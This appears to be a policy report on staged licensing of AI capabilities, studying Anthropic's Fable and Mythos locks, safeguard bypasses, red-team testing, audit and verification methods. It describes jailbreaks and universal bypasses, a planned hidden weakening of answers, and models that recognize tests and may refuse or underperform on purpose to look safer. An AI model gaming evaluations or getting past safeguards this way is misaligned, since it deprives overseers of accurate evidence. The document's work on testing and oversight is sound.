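A company can use identity checks to limit who gets a capability. These checks take away some of users' privacy and exclude people without an institution to vouch for them. They also work only if the company can verify the facts it needs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off its two newest models for everyone after a US order in June restricted foreign nationals' access to them, because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

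Each new stage of a license requires someone to open a lock, and some locks are much harder to open than others. They also differ in whether they survive on a copy that someone has downloaded:

| Lock | What it takes to open it | Does it hold on a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Training again | Largely, until someone supplies the missing text |
| Removed knowledge | Going back to an earlier copy of the model | Briefly with older methods, longer with newer ones |
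| Training to decline | Further training | No, further training can undo it |
| Safety classifier | Adjusting or retraining the classifier | No, whoever runs the copy can leave it out |
| Limits on tools | Granting a permission | No, whoever runs the copy chooses its tools |
| Identity checks | Approving a user | No, nobody checks |

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on June 9, 2026, have the same weights but different restrictions. Anyone could use Fable, while only a small group of organizations that defend important software could use Mythos, which had the cybersecurity restrictions lifted. In April, the company had given an earlier Mythos model to a similar group and said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough.

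When one of Fable's classifiers detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The classifiers also screen for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model.

This design lowers a capability only to the level of the fallback model. Anthropic reported that Fable made no progress on tests of offensive hacking when the classifiers blocked its answers outright. With the fallback on, Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. A regulator who approved this arrangement would in effect be licensing Opus 4.8 for the locked tasks.

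Outside the locked capability, the model can stay largely available. More than 95% of early Fable sessions involved no fallback, and Anthropic says Fable was effectively as good as Mythos in those sessions.

Under one of the original locks, Fable would have secretly weakened its answers to requests about building frontier AI models. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company reversed the decision within 48 hours after a strong backlash, and such requests now go visibly to an Opus model. A hidden lock would also be a problem under a license, because a customer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or someone weakened it on purpose.

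### The safety margin

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into harmful (such as building a chain of software exploits), ambiguous (such as looking for vulnerabilities), and harmless. Fable's classifiers were set to block the first two groups, plus a "safety margin" of requests that the company considers probably harmless. A trick that gets slightly past the classifiers therefore usually unlocks only requests in that margin. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier launch.

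An example with invented numbers shows how catching a few more harmful requests can mean blocking many more harmless ones. Suppose a million biology requests include 100 from people who want to do harm. A classifier that flags 1% of the harmless requests catches 90 of the 100. To catch 99, the developer has to make it so sensitive that it flags 20% of the harmless requests. That blocks about 190,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 21,000 for each additional harmful request caught. This may be worth it if one missed request could help someone make a biological weapon, but surely isn't if it could only lead to a stolen password.

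The fallback could also be far more common in some professions than the reported average of under 5% of sessions. If 3% of users worked in security or biology and met the fallback in 90% of their sessions, while everyone else met it in 2%, the average would be 4.6%. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade magazine CSO that in early testing Fable sent even routine work to Opus 4.8, including incident response and basic forensics. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that some legitimate scientific and security work would also be sent to Opus 4.8.

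A classifier's false alarms are more likely to interrupt long tasks than short ones. If it wrongly fires on one step in a thousand, a five-step chat has a 0.5% chance of an interruption and a 200-step coding job has an 18% chance. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. The added risk of a false alarm at each step may explain that figure.

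Anthropic's tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, give a rough estimate of how much the lock lowers performance. On a newer edition of the same benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that the tasks involve things like physics simulation and formal proofs, not hacking, and calls the gap real because each score has a standard error of about two points. That is a little too confident, because if the errors are independent, the gap is only about 1.8 times its own standard error. But the two models have identical weights and Anthropic itself attributes the gap to its older cyber safeguards, so that explanation is probably right, even if the size of the effect is uncertain.

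The fallback also creates a risk, because the requests that look most dangerous go to the weaker model. In one security test of Fable 5.1 that paddo describes, the fallback model answered 64% of requests and accounted for every successful attack. None of Fable's own 2,826 answers let an attack through. Anthropic also found that Fable with its fallbacks behaves slightly worse than Mythos alone, because the fallback models answer some requests that Mythos would refuse. Refusing these requests outright would avoid the risk, but honest users whose requests look dangerous would get no answer.

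### The biology lock from June to November

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked. The News International published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) the day after the launch.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. Mythos 5 had outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without being trained for the task. Gene therapy depends on such viruses, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one. Anthropic had also judged that the model could help make known weapons but fell short of its threshold for helping with new ones. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models."

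The viral-shell test shows that a general-purpose model can acquire a specialist skill unnoticed. But shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting, and the virus was one that drug developers use, so the result falls far short of showing that the model could design a weapon. Anthropic said it chose such a broad lock mainly for speed. A precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, and nobody could have used Fable for anything in the meantime.

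On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the lock. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, spelled out harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% in the company's testing. Fable could now help people interpret lab results, study biology and do clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so drug developers gained very little.

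The evidence for this step concerned the classifier used as the lock, and nobody had shown that Fable itself was less dangerous than in June. Anthropic had built a classifier that could better tell a patient from a virologist, and checked that it "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The announcement doesn't give the rate at which harmful requests got through, which is the number a regulator would want most. A developer can cut fallbacks by 85% by making a classifier either more precise or more lenient, and the figure alone doesn't show which happened.

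In September the more capable Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5. Its *System Card* (2026) again places it below the threshold for new weapons, "with some uncertainty," and reports the same biological safeguards. However, some professionals can now get around those safeguards through a Life Sciences Verification Program, set up with the US government, which gives them a version of Mythos suited to research and development. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced the first participants.

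*Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's biological and chemical risk assessment, objects that the assessment rests largely on subjective evidence and that Anthropic has disclosed no outside assessment of these risks, though it has for some others. The criticism matters more in September than it did in June, because a lock on nearly all biology protects people even if the company has misjudged the model, while a narrow lock depends on the company knowing which parts of biology are dangerous.

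Anthropic had expanded the program again by November, when Fable 5.2 came out, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The public model still sent many biology questions to Opus 5. Over five months, ordinary users regained access to everyday biology, and vetted scientists gained access to research biology, which remained locked for everyone else.

At the end of June, after Amazon researchers reported a way past Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, the company added a classifier that blocked the method in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding and debugging. In September it began letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, though the model may not write exploits for those vulnerabilities. The company says its cyber safeguards now block 60% fewer harmless requests. Part of that reduction comes from the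 new permission and part from a better classifier, and only the better classifier is progress in locking one capability while leaving the rest available.

### Trusted access programs

In May 2025, Anthropic said it was already exempting some users from its weapons classifiers. It vetted them by hand, considering whether the organization was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept its information secure. The two verification programs of 2026 do this on a larger scale. Each unlocks one field and leaves the other restrictions in place, so a biologist with access to Mythos still can't use it to write exploits. This is probably the best evidence so far that a developer can unlock capabilities one at a time.

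Security teams had to wait longer than biologists for a general way to get access to Mythos. In September the Cyber Verification Program offered only weaker models with fewer restrictions. By November, teams could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Customers who don't qualify can get some of the benefit through Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan a company's code for flaws and suggest repairs. Its users receive the findings but don't give the model instructions. The same compromise would suit other dual-use tasks where the useful output is narrow.

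OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios. Anthropic's November comparison of models lists GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI seems to offer a separate model for security work, whereas Anthropic sells one model with different classifiers. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives a less restricted service to select institutions that already have a contract with the company. OpenAI weighs their governance, biosafety and security controls. It admits that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

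Both companies vet mainly through institutions, which makes sense because a university has a biosafety committee and a reputation to lose. As a result, a graduate student in a small lab or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have to use the weaker model. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organizations. Vetting establishes who a customer is when they apply, but it can't guarantee that every employee is honest or that nobody steals an account, which is one reason Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days by default.

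### Why general-purpose models are hard cases

The locks above work best on capabilities with clear boundaries, which the most worrying capabilities lack. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom that makes people's blood pressure collapse. An engineer who wants to repair a flaw has to find it first, as an attacker would. In these cases, the request may contain nothing that distinguishes a legitimate user from a malicious one. Even a better classifier then can't tell them apart, so the developer has to vet the user or lock both out.

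Anthropic's September rule draws the line between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it. That line is about as sensible as any other, but attackers also need to find vulnerabilities, and defenders often need to demonstrate an exploit before anyone will pay for the repair. Those defenders now have to apply for verification.

A regulator might have good reasons to permit a model to read scientific papers, plan experiments and order supplies at one stage, but the three abilities together might amount to something the regulator meant to lock. A user can also do the harmless parts of a project on the licensed model and the rest on another company's. A license that lists permitted tasks one by one would not prevent either, and a classifier may miss both if it judges each request alone. Regulators could require developers to look for patterns across requests, but developers would then have to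 keep more of what users type.

Some abilities are discovered only after a model is released. In 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, by Kojima and colleagues, reported that asking an OpenAI model to think step by step raised its accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model was already on sale and had not been changed. If its license had locked advanced arithmetic based on the first score, that decision would have relied on a large underestimate of what users could do. The same could happen with a dangerous skill, and the viral-shell result suggests it can happen without anyone intending it.

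Public test scores may hide such growth. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score lower than their predecessors on risky biology questions because they refuse more of them, while frontier models keep improving on the questions they do answer. A regulator who saw only the locked version's scores could think the danger was shrinking.

There are two ways to lock abilities that nobody can list in advance. A license can name the forbidden tasks and allow the rest, but then any harmful task its drafters didn't think of stays allowed. Or it can lock a whole field and add exceptions as evidence comes in, which is roughly what Anthropic did with biology. The second approach is safer but much more irritating. It also requires the developer to show that an exception is harmless, so it fits a staged license better, provided that somebody keeps adding exceptions.

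A lock also becomes less useful as ordinary models improve. On Anthropic's November protein-design test, its cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with safeguards off, against 79.1% for its flagship, September's Mythos 5.1. A license that locked protein design only in the flagship would have been out of date in about two months. The license would have to cover every model that reaches the level of concern, including the fallback.

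### Published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the last three locks in the table no longer apply, because they were never part of the model. The new owner can also quickly remove refusals learned in training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that customers can sometimes strip protections from a hosted model too, through a service for customizing it, but the company can detect and stop them.

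A license on the original model also gives little assurance about models derived from it. People train copies further, merge them with other models, compress them to run on cheaper machines and build them into agents, then publish the results for others to alter. Public repositories hold millions of models, many of them derived from a fairly small number of originals. Nobody has to test the derived models before people use them, even if the original passed every test.

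Publishing weights also has benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. Hospitals can run a model without sending records to another company, researchers can repeat each other's experiments, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model to their language even if its maker never would. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but models have become far more capable since then.

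Of the six locks, only filtered data and the newer removal methods offer much protection once the weights are public, and even those mainly make unlocking harder. Three hundred million tokens is a lot of specialist text for one person to collect, but very little compared with the trillions used to train a large model. A regulator could still let a developer publish a filtered model and host the complete one behind classifiers and identity checks. The public could then keep the filtered model's weights, but the developer would have to pay for training twice.

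## How could a regulator verify that a capability lock works?

When a company hosts a model, the weights, classifiers and list of approved users are on its computers, so a regulator can't easily tell whether a capability lock works. The regulator has to find out whether the company is running the licensed version, whether the lock holds when skilled people attack it, and whether it is still in place after the next update.

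### Is the company running the licensed version?

The simplest tool is a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights. Changing one weight changes the whole fingerprint. A regulator can store the fingerprint of the model that passed its tests and check whether a file on the company's servers has the same one. Even if it does, the company may be using a different file to answer customers.

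An auditor can also check whether a public service is running the licensed model by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. Language models choose words partly at random, but each model favors some words over others. The auditor sends the same prompts to both many times, then calculates whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from one model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this for four of Meta's open Llama models. Of the 31 commercial services they checked, 11 gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's published weights. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time.

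A mismatch between the deployed model's answers and a trusted copy's doesn't prove cheating, since the company may have compressed the model to save money. A model altered only on virology would still match the trusted copy on a test about history. If the model is secret, the auditor also needs the company to supply the trusted copy. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes judging a model from its output alone as unreliable, even when the answers are good.

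Developers can train a behavioral fingerprint into a model, so that a few odd, secret prompts produce odd but predictable answers. This helps an owner recognize a stolen copy. It is less useful to a regulator checking on the owner, who knows the prompts and could make any other model give the same answers.

Attestation relies on secure hardware. When a processor loads a program, it measures the program and signs the result with a secret key stored in the chip. The regulator checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the licensed version. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), an individual's survey of the field, treats Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips as the practical way to do this for large models, and describes a product from Tinfoil that ties a fingerprint of the weights to the attestation. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Jianwei Zhu, Hang Yin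 and colleagues (2024) found that the protection slowed most typical requests by less than 7%.

Attestation works well against a careless company or an outside hacker, but much less well against a dishonest owner, because the company under inspection owns the building where the chips are and so has physical access to them. In October 2025, academic researchers with physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000 extracted attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. A dishonest developer could use such keys to forge an attestation. Attestation also covers only the servers that the company declares.

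Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in the hardware. In November 2026, Anthropic and several academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that anyone can download. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a fingerprint. It can then attach a mathematical proof to any reply, showing that those weights produced it. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

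The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports how long each step takes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to compute and then covers roughly 16 million requests. One Nvidia H100 produces proofs at about 110 tokens a second, so a reply of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds. Checking its proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin, so FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster.

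Proving a reply still takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as producing it, so no company will prove every reply, but an auditor needs only a sample. At these speeds, proving 300 replies would occupy one chip for about 47 minutes, and checking the proofs would take about an hour and a half. If the auditor picks the replies after customers have received them, the company can't follow the rules only for replies it knows will be audited.

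FlashProve proves which weights produced a reply but not which controls were applied, a serious limitation for staged licenses. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a valid proof wouldn't show which of them produced the reply. For a regulator to verify Fable's lock, Anthropic would also have to prove that the licensed classifiers had checked the request and that the service had acted on their results. Proving the classifiers' work should take less computation because they are smaller than the model, but someone still has to build the system. The FlashProve team also doesn't guarantee that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code all match.

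A method that needs less computation may come from privacy research. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes how to verify a model's computation using techniques that let a provider run the model without reading the customer's request. This would help auditors, because a provider that can't read a request can't recognize it as a test. But the provider also can't watch for misuse unless the safety classifier runs under the same protection.

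| Method | What it can prove | Present cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fingerprint of the weights** | A file is identical to the licensed one | Negligible | In routine use |
| **Statistical comparison** | The answers probably come from the licensed model, on the topics tested | A few thousand requests | Works now, if the auditor has a trusted copy |
| **Attestation** | A declared server loaded the licensed software | Usually under 7% slower | On sale, but weak against an owner with physical access |
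| **Cryptographic proof** | The committed weights produced this reply | 72 to 94 times normal computing for each reply proved | Prototype |

### Does the lock hold when people try to break it?

Testing a lock starts with elicitation, in which testers try to get the most out of a model. The regulator needs scores for the model with the lock off, the same model with the lock on, and the best model that anyone can already use. If they solve 80, 32 and 30 of 100 hacking tasks, respectively, the lock blocks nearly all of the ability that the new model adds. If the locked model solves 60 instead, most of that added ability is still available.

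Those numbers are invented, and the first is hard to get. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities without writing more and harder tasks. A regulator in that position knows that the model is very capable without the lock, but not how capable.

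Outside testers then attack the locked version. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have studied more than 30 frontier systems and found a way past the safeguards of every one. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the time needed to find a universal bypass, a single method that gets past a model's safety rules in general, rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Hours of effort are a sensible measure of a lock's strength because most locks seem to fail after enough of them.

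The rule of three, used earlier to put an upper bound on errors per patient, can also put one on successful attacks per hour. If a lock survives 1,000 hours of testing, the true rate could still be as high as one success in 333 hours. At that rate, attackers who together spent 100,000 hours could succeed 300 times, assuming they are as skilled as the testers and each hour has the same chance of success. They could easily reach that total by running 2,000 AI agents for 50 hours each.

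Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking Anthropic's early weapons classifiers without finding a universal bypass. In February 2025 the company opened a newer version to the public for about a week, and about 340 people spent some 3,700 hours attacking it. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal bypass. The versions differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but finding no universal bypass in 3,000 hours is compatible with finding up to about four in the next 3,700.

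A bug bounty keeps this kind of testing going by inviting outsiders to report weaknesses, usually for money. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic opened a program for reports of ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Bounties attract people with ideas the company's testers never had. But they measure safety poorly, because people who fail rarely file a report. A month with no reports could reflect 10,000 hours of effort or only ten, so a regulator should ask the company to record how much time participants spend.

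The US government has also tested Fable's safeguards. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined them before and after the June repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." This evidence is welcome because CAISI has no product to sell. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't state how long CAISI tried, what methods it used or how often it succeeded, and a regulator would need that information to issue a license. Anthropic has made a voluntary commitment to give the government early access to future models and their safeguards, along with engineers and computing power for the tests.

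### Scoring a safeguard failure

Some bypasses matter far more than others, but in June there was no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. The US order that took Fable offline came after Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. When Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

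With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, the company has started to draft a common scale. The proposal scores a bypass on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the bypass takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available.
- **Breadth** is the number of different harmful tasks that the same method unlocks.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the result into an attack. A method that works on the first try scores high.
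- **Discoverability** is how easily someone else could get hold of the method. One that is already online scores high.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain. With a shared scale, officials might have chosen a milder response than the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable from the public for more than two weeks. A regulator could also write the scores into a staged license. For example, a high score on the first two criteria could require the developer to restore the stricter stage within a day, while a low score could allow a month for repairs.

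The proposal as published in June has no numerical thresholds and no rule for combining the scores. Discoverability can also rise suddenly if someone posts the method, so scores need to be dated and rechecked. The first criterion can miss gradual increases because it compares a bypass with whatever is available at the time. Suppose each new model's bypass gives attackers 10% more ability than existing tools do. Each would score low, but after ten such models attackers would have 2.6 times the ability they started with. A regulator would also want to compare each bypass with what was available on a fixed date, such as the day it granted the license.

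Who does the scoring also matters. Anthropic tested the weaker models itself and had an obvious interest in the result. An outsider could repeat those tests cheaply, since most of the models were commercially available, but couldn't repeat a test of a bypass in a model that only the developer can run.

### When a model recognizes a test

All of these tests assume that the model behaves the same way with examiners as with customers, but it may not. Test prompts tend to be tidier than real ones and to involve unrealistically convenient files, and a capable model can detect the difference. It might then refuse a request that it would grant to a customer, which would make the lock look stronger than it is. Or it might do a task badly on purpose, which would make a dangerous capability look absent and not worth locking.

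METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) linked models' ability to recognize tests to possible overconfidence in Anthropic's conclusions. A year later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists this problem among its limitations: "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe."

METR reviewed part of that later report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that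 Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was light, based only on the company's internal report, and it concerns models that act against their developer's wishes. A lock against dishonest customers is easier to test, but the finding about capabilities applies to both. If a system is safe mostly because the model isn't very capable yet, a more capable model needs new evidence of safety even if every safeguard stays the same.

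Testers have often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and found that it had recognized the test. This works only if the written reasoning mentions the test. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

Because a model may recognize that it is being tested, a regulator has reason to prefer locks that don't depend on the model's cooperation. If the agent from the first section doesn't have the password to a bank's live servers, recognizing the test doesn't give it access. Trained refusals are the most exposed to this risk, because the same model that can detect the test also controls whether it answers. A separate classifier is less exposed because the main model doesn't control it.

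### Does the lock survive updates?

Fable's locks changed at the end of June, on August 7 and in September. An annual audit, such as Illinois will require from 2028, would have covered at most one of those versions. A developer can also weaken a lock without changing the model, by adjusting a classifier's threshold, adding an account to the list of exempt users or connecting a new tool.

A log audit can cover the time between inspections. The company records every change to the system and every request, along with the version that handled it. If each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, nobody can later delete an entry without leaving a trace. The auditor reruns a random sample of the requests on a deposited copy of the licensed system. This works only if the log is complete, which the auditor can check against customers' bills. If customers paid for 10 million requests and the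 log has 9.9 million, the auditor should ask about the missing 1%. The company also has to keep the records until the audit. Under Anthropic's 30-day default retention period for Mythos, a quarterly auditor might find two-thirds of them deleted.

Logs contain people's medical questions and companies' confidential code, which is one reason to limit an auditor to a sample. Logs also show only what the AI company chose to record. A resident inspector working inside the company can ask why an account has an exemption or attend the meeting where someone proposes one. American nuclear plants have had such inspectors for decades.

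AI companies have begun to try something similar. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. During those months, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, with company computers and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

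Early results show that such access can reveal disagreements a licensing authority needs to know about. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public can't judge who is right, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. A regulator would have to see that evidence in full, even if it kept it confidential.

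*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, its staff have close social ties to the company, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. The last point is the strongest. A bank can't send its examiners away when they become inconvenient, but Anthropic can ask the six people from METR to leave. Invited evaluators can still find faults in a capability lock, as the three weeks of attacks showed. Whether they can make the company fix those faults depends on who holds the power to inspect.

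Incident reports cost much less than inspectors, but they cover only what someone has noticed. If a lock fails silently and a customer gets help with an attack, the company may never learn of it. State laws also define critical incidents narrowly. A license could require a report whenever the company confirms that someone gained access to a locked capability without permission, even if no harm followed. US aviation regulators encourage people to report near misses by shielding them from some penalties, and similar protection could work here.

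Whistleblowers matter most when the company is hiding something. An engineer who is told to exempt a big customer from the classifiers knows immediately, while an auditor may need months to find out. But engineers who report it can lose their jobs and their shares, so they need legal protection and an official they can contact.

Governments are still assembling these powers. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the state ways to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, sets out this approach and concludes that California still has to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists independent verification, incident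 reporting and whistleblower protection among ten gaps in the country's rules. The AI Security Institute relies on companies' goodwill for access, so it isn't guaranteed to see a model before release.

An auditor also needs a specific claim to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify. This objection is fair for loss of control, which has no settled methods of measurement, but capability locks are more promising. A license could require the developer to make a claim that an outsider can test, such as "This service answers fewer than one in 1,000 requests for exploit code from unverified users."

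### An audit with 300 checks

Suppose a developer has promised to lock exploit-writing for ordinary users, but 1% of requests reach a version without the lock, perhaps because one server in a hundred was forgotten. The auditor sends 300 requests that the lock should block and looks for any that get through. Each has a 99% chance of reaching a locked server, so the chance that all 300 do is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The audit therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one unlocked reply.

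Smaller leaks take many more checks:

| Share of requests that reach the unlocked version | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

At a few cents per request, even the last row is affordable. The difficulty is in the assumptions, one of which is that a working lock never leaks. Real classifiers miss some requests, and if the licensed lock lets through 1% of the auditor's attempts, about three of the 300 will succeed even when the lock is working as licensed. The auditor would then have to distinguish a 1% success rate from one of about 2%, which takes roughly 1,600 checks for similar confidence.

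The audit also depends on each request having an independent 1% chance of reaching the unlocked version. If the developer has instead unlocked 1% of accounts, and the auditor sends all 300 requests from one account, the chance of finding the problem is 1%. The auditor would need about 300 separate accounts.

Above all, the checks have to look like ordinary requests. If the company can recognize 270 of the 300 checks and send them to a locked server, only 30 are real checks, and the chance of finding the leak falls from 95% to 26%. If it recognizes all of them, the auditor has no chance of finding the leak, however many checks it sends.

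### How Volkswagen passed its tests

For years, Volkswagen deceived emissions regulators with software that detected when a car was being tested. American officials tested diesel cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. In its notice of violation of September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency said the software detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The car ran its full pollution controls during a test but reduced them on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

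Researchers at West Virginia University found the evidence by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where two Volkswagens exceeded the legal emissions limit by 5 to 35 times. More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the cars would have passed every one. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but California's regulator retested them and found that they still polluted too much.

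According to the facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, an employee told California officials about the software in August 2015, against superiors' instructions. The company formally admitted it in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. Exposing the software took road tests, an employee who disobeyed orders, and regulators' power to withhold approval.

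An AI company would find cheating easier than Volkswagen did. It can see the account, payment card, network address and full text of every request, and it can change how it treats one customer without recalling a product. It could also mislead an auditor by accident, for example by exempting government accounts from a classifier experiment. A model that recognizes tests can also mislead an auditor without anyone at the company intending it.

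An auditor could measure what ordinary customers receive, much as a car can be tested by driving it on real roads. It could buy access through many unremarkable accounts, write requests in the style of real users and spread them over months. It could also ask customers to volunteer some of their exchanges. Choosing replies from a complete log afterwards is better still, because the company has to treat every request as one the auditor may pick. None of these methods fully solves the problem of a model that recognizes tests, because real requests for the dangerous capability are scarce and someone still has to write test requests.

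### What a regulator can verify today

*Beyond Training* rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on models in use. Fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology, but they are ready only for a cooperative company and users of low to medium skill. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The table makes a similar division for capability locks.

| | Verifiable now from outside | Verifiable with the developer's cooperation | Not yet possible to show |
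|---|---|---|---|
| **Licensed version** | Whether answers match a model with public weights | Whether declared servers run the licensed files, and which weights produced a sampled reply | That no undeclared server exists, or that the licensed classifiers handled every request |
| **Strength of the lock** | Whether known attacks still work, and how many hours of new attacks fail | How much ability the lock holds back, from tests with the lock off | That no bypass exists, or that a model behaves the same when it recognizes a test |
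| **Updates** | Whether a fixed set of checks gives different results from last month | Which settings and exemptions changed, from logs and resident inspectors | That a company determined to deceive has recorded every change |

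## Who decides when a capability is unlocked?

An inspector can confirm that a capability restriction works without having any say over when it is lifted. In the United States, AI companies made that decision until June 2026, when the Trump administration began to intervene in releases. No law specified how it should intervene. Events over the following months show what a staged license needs besides technical evidence.

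### From a voluntary order to an export ban

The administration struggled to agree even on a voluntary scheme. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the White House called off a signing ceremony in May with about three hours to go, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks had telephoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become licensing in practice.

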